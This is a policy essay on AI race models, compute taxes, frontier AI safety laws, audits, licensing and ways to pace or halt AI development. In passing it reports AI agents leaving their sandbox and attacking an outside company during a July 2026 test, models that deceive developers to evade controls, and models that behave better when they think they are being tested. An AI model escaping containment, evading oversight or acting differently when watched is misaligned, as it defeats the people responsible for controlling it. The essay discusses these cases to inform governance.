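An older model explains why firms reduce safety precautions even when the price of compute stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

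If no team knows anybody's capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when

**s = μ ÷ (en)**

with a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams produce a 50% risk of disaster and five produce 80%. If e falls to ½, two teams take no risk at all.

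This model doesn't include the price of compute, so a tax could work only by changing something else. It might drive out some teams or share the winner's profits so that losing matters less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to the second possibility, with companies committing to share extreme profits.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to estimate the effect of a smaller prize. In it, three labs advance from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main case, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that limited every lab's research in the labs' joint interest would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.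 These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

In Gan's main case, the extra prize for commercial leadership is worth three times what each lab would keep without it. Cutting the prize by two thirds slows the race and reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. A tax on the winner's extra profits might therefore slow the race, but Sanders's tax on every large company's stock would not.

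In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms increases the danger. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) It also finds that the effect of giving each firm more resources reverses at a critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to pursue both safety and speed. A tax that drained those resources could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

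In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the businesses that buy AI generally increases the provider's spending on safety, but only against harms that cost those businesses money.

### What rivals know about one another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether the teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety.

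Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion because the firms in their model can watch each other and react. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow, both may continue until disaster. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop itself. Better monitoring doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and only very fast detection prevents this.

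In this model, competition keeps firms advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit from doing so exceeds the rate of disaster. A flat tax on profits doesn't change that percentage, so it doesn't make firms stop sooner, but a tax rate that rises with a system's capability would.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development while safety improves at a steady rate. Firms race when risk is low, but when risk is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up. Either outcome is possible in between. Faster safety progress shortens the wait and makes a pause easier to sustain, so alignment research has a benefit beyond the safeguards it produces. However, firms may still race even when safety improves very quickly, and a pause is harder to maintain when capabilities are secret.

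### What the models leave out

A government that taxes its companies might then quietly compensate them to stay ahead of a rival country. Jensen and colleagues leave this out by assuming that one authority sets the price of compute and wants only safety. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the players, but a full answer would need to include both companies and states, and the possibility that development moves abroad.

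Jensen and colleagues also ignore what happens to the tax revenue. If it paid for alignment research that every firm could use, A would rise. In the worked example with θ at 0.5, A would have to rise by 41% to cancel the harm from quadrupling the price. Nobody knows whether the revenue could buy that much progress. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes revenue through a go-between that helps companies share compute and data and charges a fee large enough to offset the extra risk from their faster progress. But this assumes that the money can offset the risk.

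A constraint also reduces risk less when it exempts some firms. Gan calculates the effect of slowing one of three labs to the pace of the common rule while leaving the other two unconstrained. The other two also slow down a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it covered all three. A tax that missed two of the three leading developers might do no better.

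Firms in most of these models either race or hold back, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may also delay its product to learn from its rivals' experiments. Taxing those experiments would make waiting more attractive. That could slow frontier development, but it could also leave more firms closely matched when they resume.

### What to measure

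The most useful measurement is how fast safety compute must grow with performance compute to keep a system equally safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) provides an early result for Pythia, a family of small language models. The compute needed to defend a model against hostile inputs grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. The compute needed for the model's original training grew faster.

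If all safety work followed this pattern, a tax on all compute would make identical firms less safe. That is a reason to be cautious about such a tax, but the evidence is weak. Resisting hostile inputs is different from avoiding deception, and the paper shows mathematically that results from small models can underestimate how quickly the burden grows in large ones. Models could also score perfectly on its safety measure while hidden failures increased. Researchers should repeat the measurement for deception and sabotage on the largest models they can use.

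Regulators should also track how companies divide their compute and whether the safety share falls when prices rise. Records of large training runs won't be enough. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and producing training data, where a company could cut safety work without outsiders noticing.

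The gaps between companies matter because a small lead can be more dangerous than a large one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* suggests that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though the estimates overlap, and that Anthropic was well behind both. Compute is only a rough measure of which company is ahead, so regulators would also need confidential tests of unreleased models.

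They should also find out how much a head start is worth. In Gan's main case, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds of commercial leadership against a given rival by 2.5. If leadership depended half as strongly on arrival dates, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. To tell which case is closer to reality, they could measure how often customers switch to a better model and how much profit the first company keeps after rivals catch up.

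## Write licences, audits and legal duties

Regulators can make few of these measurements unless the law requires companies to give them access. A law on frontier developers must specify which companies it covers, what they must show, who checks it and when, and what happens if they fail. These details matter more than what the law is called, because a licence that officials grant to every applicant constrains developers less than a strict duty to admit auditors.

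Legislators can choose among four kinds of rule. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of each.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What it might have changed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | The public would have learned of the attack, but only afterwards |
| Mandatory audit | Let an outsider check whether it follows its plans | An auditor might have noticed earlier that OpenAI ran such tests without its usual protections |
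| Approval | Get permission before training, internal use or release | OpenAI would have had to show beforehand that its sandboxes were secure |
| Emergency power | Stop when an authority orders it to | An official could have halted the test, if somebody had raised the alarm |

Disclosure and audits leave the company free to proceed. Only approval and emergency powers let a government stop it.

### The 2023 licensing proposal

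The best-known early case for licences is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argues that ordinary product rules wouldn't work for frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, and copies can spread quickly.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help write safety standards, make developers register and report, and give an authority the power to enforce the standards. The strongest form of enforcement they considered was a licence, which a developer would need to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one at all. The standards would require developers to assess a model's dangers, let outsiders examine it, base the decision to release on the results, and keep watching for problems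 afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues offered licensing as an option to explore, and they worried that it could slow innovation and favour large incumbents.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws on frontier models, and none adopted the licence. California's legislators also dropped the weaker requirements of third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, which were in earlier state proposals according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

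Anyone who revives the licence must decide whether it applies before training, internal use or release. Before training there is no model to test, so a developer can show only how large the run will be, how it will protect the resulting model, and which findings would make it stop. Before internal use there is a model to examine, and the July agents did their damage during internal use. Approval before release is the easiest to enforce because launches are public, but it comes too late to prevent harm during research. A licence meant to prevent loss of control should therefore cover internal use, with a lighter check before the largest training runs.

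### The four laws

The three American states use the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models. Its strictest rules for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the duties for the largest models.

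| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the European Commission names the model |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Any developer that offers such a model in the EU |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it |
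| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
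| Must a developer get permission to train? | No | No | No | No |
| Can officials block a model? | No | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |

Lawyers disagree about how New York's act defines a catastrophe. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it means harm to 100 people and that the act covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Davis Wright Tremaine, describing the amended act, calls the three states' definitions virtually identical, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Levi and colleagues' figures probably come from the act before its amendment.

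None of these four laws can stop a company from building a dangerous system. The state laws punish developers that hide or break their plans, but allow them to follow a poor plan openly. The European Commission has more power, because it can examine a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from sale in Europe. A company could still train the model in Texas and use it there for its own research.

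The American penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, whereas the European maximum of 3% would cost it $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The fines matter mainly because they come with a public finding that the company broke its own safety plan, which could drive away customers and staff and lead to lawsuits.

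### What disclosure catches and misses

Disclosure still does some good. Anthropic says that SB 53 requires practices that responsible developers had already adopted voluntarily, so nobody can quietly abandon them as competition intensifies. A company that wants to keep its safeguards no longer has to fear that a rival will secretly drop the same ones, provided that both wrote them into their frameworks.

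The Californian law also covers how a company uses its models internally, which older product rules did not. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

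The definition of a reportable incident is narrower. It covers certain failures that kill or injure somebody, harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The July break-in injured nobody and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have applied. That clause requires "materially increased catastrophic risk" and excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied, but a company that wanted to stay silent could have argued that it had no duty to report. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model leaves its sandbox or attacks an outside computer, even if nobody is hurt.

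The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a startup with billions from investors but no product to sell could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without publishing a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, though its report on each new model could cover only basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Revenue indicates how much paperwork a company can handle, but it is a poor measure of danger, particularly for a company that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

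*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. The EU's strict liability rules for products take effect on December 9. Liability works well for ordinary injuries but is less effective against a catastrophe, because a developer cannot pay damages that exceed its assets (the judgment-proof problem).

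### Who checks, and who pays them

A published plan is useful only if someone can check whether the company follows it. The law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism for checking this in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification.

Each year from 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor who knows the technical side of frontier safety. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor will check the company's compliance and internal controls, list each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

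The Illinois audit tests whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, but the company decides whether those promises are good enough. The audit could have caught what happened in July if OpenAI had promised in its framework to keep monitoring on during evaluations. Without that promise, the auditor could have found OpenAI fully compliant. A stronger law would set minimum contents for the framework or give an agency the power to set them.

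Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. Illinois requires screening for conflicts of interest, which helps. Accountants who audit company books face the same conflict, but they need a licence and can lose it. AI auditors don't yet belong to a comparable profession.

A government could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. Illinois already has part of this arrangement, since its law lets the state divide administrative costs among large developers. Extending those fees to audits would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company.

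In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a bill in July that covers similar ground, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

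### Anthropic's draft bill and the power to stop a model

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what the government would have to show before it could block a model:

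1. The model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk.
2. The risk is of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
3. The harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't mention the harm from not blocking the model.

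Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license them instead. Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, and Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and with provisions for failed containment and for AI that automates AI research.

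The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. If he is right, passing the draft would be worse for safety than passing no law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace and chemical dangers and said that such a substantial power needs protection against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said that the damage threshold came from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also promised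 to rewrite the section on state laws.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. He points out that the government can already do this more crudely. Earlier in 2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to take two models, Mythos and Fable 5, offline for everyone, so the company's fear of arbitrary orders has some basis.

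The July break-in suggests that Anthropic's procedure would be too slow. More than 50 agents were using the message board within hours of its creation. Under the draft, an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours to report it, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the period starts only when the assessment is complete. Commerce would then have to prepare a case and, since nobody had died, convince a judge that the same agents were about to do something far worse.

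A better rule would let Commerce suspend a model immediately, but only for 14 days unless a judge extended the suspension. The law could forbid a second suspension on the same evidence, which would limit the abuse that worries Cimino. Two weeks without sales would cost a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue about $380 million. If the feared disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm, the suspension is worth it if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than about 0.004 percentage points. Even if customers lost ten times as much as the developer, the threshold would be about 0.04 percentage points.

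### Where to draw the compute line

Sacks, by contrast, objected that the Anthropic draft was too broad. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his October post, in which he granted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to bear.

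He is right about the arithmetic. At $1.40 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the price of renting an older Nvidia chip in the earlier tax example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $14 million, which many startups can afford. But his objection is about where the threshold sits and how heavy the duties are, so it is no reason to reject the whole approach. The states' revenue test already spares small companies most of the work. A threshold based on a company's annual compute spending would do this better, because it would still cover a rich developer with no sales.

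A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, in two opposite ways. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, and that the price of compute falls by 30% a year.

| Year | Compute to match a leading model of 2026 | Cost of matching it | Cost of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
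| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | $330 million | $98 million |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $76 million | $69 million |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | $18 million | $48 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $4 million | $34 million |
| 2031 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | $1 million | $24 million |

A model as capable as today's best would fall below the three states' threshold by 2029 and the European one by 2031. If today's best models can help someone make a biological weapon, the law would then stop covering models that can do the same. Meanwhile, the cost of crossing the states' threshold would fall from $140 million to $24 million, so the law would cover more small companies. Raising the threshold to protect those companies would exempt even more capable models.

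California's SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

It would be simpler to let an agency adjust the compute threshold every year and to add a second trigger based on what a model can do. The rules would then cover any model that passed a set level in tests of, say, biological or hacking skill, however little compute went into it. The European Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is capable enough. The compute threshold would still be necessary because it is the only trigger a developer can apply before training begins.

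### Can anybody prove that a model is safe?

The strongest objection to all these rules is that a law can demand only the proof that science can provide. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards. Such standards exist for checking whether a company followed a procedure, but no accepted test can establish that a highly capable model won't act against the people who run it.

Some of the difficulty is statistical. If a model has a chance p of failing on each task, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p. A developer that runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day could still fail almost a thousand times daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests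 without a failure.

Even that assumes the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's work on scheming found that its models behaved better when they thought somebody was testing them, which is reason to doubt the second assumption. An official who demands a certificate of safety may get a long document that proves very little, and the public may trust the system more because of it.

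Supporters of licensing can reply that the burden of proof belongs on the developer, just as a drug company must show that its drug is safe before selling it. Under Carlsmith's strict version of licensing, an application fails if the science is too weak to support a safety case, so companies that want to proceed have a strong reason to pay for better science.

This reply answers the objection, but it means that supporters of a licence have to defend it as a ban when nobody can meet the standard. They also have to expect pressure on the regulator to accept whatever evidence the companies can produce. A law that requires proof of safety without describing acceptable proof makes that outcome more likely.

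Legislators can limit the problem by separating what outsiders can check today from what they can't. Without a theory of alignment, an inspector can still find out whether a sandbox is connected to the internet, whether monitoring is on during evaluations, who can copy the model, and whether the company investigated the last warning. OpenAI fell short on several of these in July. A law could now make meeting all of them a condition of running a frontier model. For systems so capable that these precautions might not contain them, the law could set a ceiling and let an agency raise it as evidence improves.

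Better evaluations would make such a licence much more valuable. Suppose companies apply to use 100 systems, of which ten are dangerous. A crude test catches six of the dangerous systems and wrongly rejects nine of the 90 safe ones. The regulator therefore approves 85 systems, of which four, or 4.7%, are dangerous. A better test misses only 5% of the dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. On average, about 0.6% of approved systems would then be dangerous, and the regulator would approve more of the safe ones. A donor who funds that improvement both supports alignment work and strengthens the constraint.

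## Work out how much time a constraint gains and what escapes it

If no company can yet meet a licence's standard, the licence stops development, and its main benefit is time for researchers to learn how to meet it. The amount of time gained depends on which activity the constraint slows and who continues despite it.

Carlsmith explains why the time matters by distinguishing safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Suppose companies will build the next level of AI in 12 months, but researchers need 18 months to learn how to make it safe. Safety progress could close the six-month gap by speeding up the research, and capability restraint could do so by slowing the companies. Either works only if risk evaluation reveals the gap early enough. The same problem arises at each new level of capability.

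Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the alignment work because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that AI will need time too. He complains that people who reject restraint, while admitting that humanity might not survive without it, are in effect planning to die if it turns out to be necessary. Opponents can answer that no feasible constraint would gain enough time. That answer is worth testing, because some well-known constraints gain almost no time.

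### Delay now or delay at the dangerous stage

Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) that a month of delay is worth most in a "critical window" just before AI becomes dangerous. During that window, researchers can experiment on systems much like the ones they fear and use those systems to help with the research.

Suppose AI capability stands at 60 points and rises by 10 points a year, and the critical window runs from 70 to 80.

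| Policy | Window opens | Time inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then the usual pace | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then 15 points a year until AI has caught up | Month 14 | 10 months |
| No pause, but half the usual pace inside the window | Month 12 | 24 months |

An early pause postpones the window without lengthening it. If progress afterwards is faster than usual, the pause removes two months of the most useful time. Calero doesn't expect AI to catch up completely, so that case is pessimistic. The extra months before the window also have some value, since legislators can write laws and inspectors can learn to monitor data centres without waiting for better models.

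Staying in the window gives thieves more time to steal a model and criminals more time to misuse it. Calero thinks that staying there without doing useful work could be worse than not slowing down at all.

Nobody knows exactly when the dangerous stage begins, and it may have begun already. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than the best human team. The project moved its forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. If the forecast is right, a delay now would come at or near the dangerous stage.

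In a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said it was too early to pause. He gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Even a 20% chance seems high enough to justify preparing a constraint now, though perhaps not applying a severe one.

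### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

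The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI progress in which better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. The forecasters compare when a given capability arrives with and without the delay, and take the median because the inputs are very uncertain. The result is small because Anthropic's other research continues throughout the delay, with help from its existing models.

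A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the next model would make research g times as fast, and the company has to do without it for D weeks. The research it misses takes this long to make up:

**delay = D × (1 − 1/g)**

If the new model would make research 7% faster, g is 1.07, and a six-week wait delays progress by about 0.4 weeks, or just under three days. If all research stopped during the wait, the delay would be the full six weeks. This formula leaves out whatever the new model would contribute by being more capable itself, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the forecasters' model.

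A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing how the company uses its compute.

### Waiting periods and caps on research

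*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that this would gain far more time than the pretraining delay, and that a cap on research compute would gain even more.

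| Measure | Modelled delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
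| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | The explosion in AI progress |

A waiting period can cause a delay longer than itself because it applies to every new AI model, and each delay slows work on the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as the table to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their agreement with the table is not independent confirmation, since any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

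Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would gain less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. The comparison is fair to the 14-day experiment, which Amodei calls a small first step, but less fair to a longer wait that an agency could extend.

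The cap comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under a 15% cap, it would have to shift most of its research compute to customers, safety work and other uses.

A formula quoted by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough check on the estimated one-year delay:

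**software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45**

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is research compute. Cutting C from 64% to 15% of the company's total, with L unchanged, multiplies the pace by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52. Research that would have taken a year then takes about 23 months. The effect could be larger, because AI researchers also run on compute, so L would fall too. It could also be smaller, because a cap on the share of compute lets a company do more research whenever it buys more chips.

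Calero's version would avoid that weakness by limiting the total amount of research compute each company may use in a year. It has three layers:

1. A hard cap on each company's research compute, for dangers that may arrive suddenly.
2. A tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, for harms that grow more gradually. Small users would pay nothing.
3. A separate limit on any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous model.

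A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can safely manage faster progress, which would give it a commercial reason to fund alignment research. Officials could also raise or lower the cap as evidence arrived. This design is better than a pause on training alone, because final training runs use only a small part of research compute and most improvements in methods come from the rest.

It is also harder to police. Calero worries that companies will split into smaller firms or record research as customer service. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In a fuller account of the loopholes, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be tolerable under a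 15% cap, though if the error means percentage points, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period matters more later, as AI does more of the research.

### Preparing to stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building an "off switch" now and deciding later whether to use it. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. Their off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Governments would have to know where the AI chips are, be able to inspect them, and agree in advance who gives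 the order and what happens to anyone who disobeys.

Barnett and Scher describe a halt with up to three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped. A pause of months or years then gives them time to arrange something more durable. Finally, a moratorium lasts until researchers can be justifiably confident that development is safe, which might take decades.

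An off switch gains no time until somebody uses it, but waiting to build it could be disastrous. If it takes two years to build and the warning comes six months before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will have its switch 18 months too late. Building the switch also requires less agreement than a halt, because people who disagree about the danger today can agree to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed that July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but it did not commit anyone to using them.

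Calero would still choose a full pause over a slowdown in some cases, for example if danger arrives abruptly and without warning, or if the necessary safety work takes so long that no slowdown could provide enough time. An off switch is most useful in those cases, while a cap suits a danger that people can see coming.

### Will progress jump when the constraint ends?

Chips and methods keep improving while a law stops companies from using them at full scale, so this overhang may cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the law ends. Nora Belrose made this objection in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment to such jumps. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, but is more sympathetic to controlling the pace.

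The objection is strong against a short pause with a fixed end date, but weaker against a cap that officials raise gradually, because companies use up some of the overhang as the cap rises. A constraint that lasts for years may also shrink the overhang by reducing demand for chips, which leaves manufacturers with less money and experience to improve them. Calero is unsure how large this effect would be.

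The overhang also makes the constraint harder to enforce while it lasts. As forbidden capabilities become cheaper to reach, more people can afford to break the rules, and each of them has more to gain. Until researchers have finished their work, a government therefore has to enforce the limit more strictly each year or let capabilities rise.

### Research that inspectors cannot see

Carlsmith considers algorithmic progress much harder to restrain than access to compute. A better training method can fit in a short document, which is easier to hide than a large data centre. As methods improve, any compute that has escaped inspection can be used to train more powerful AI.

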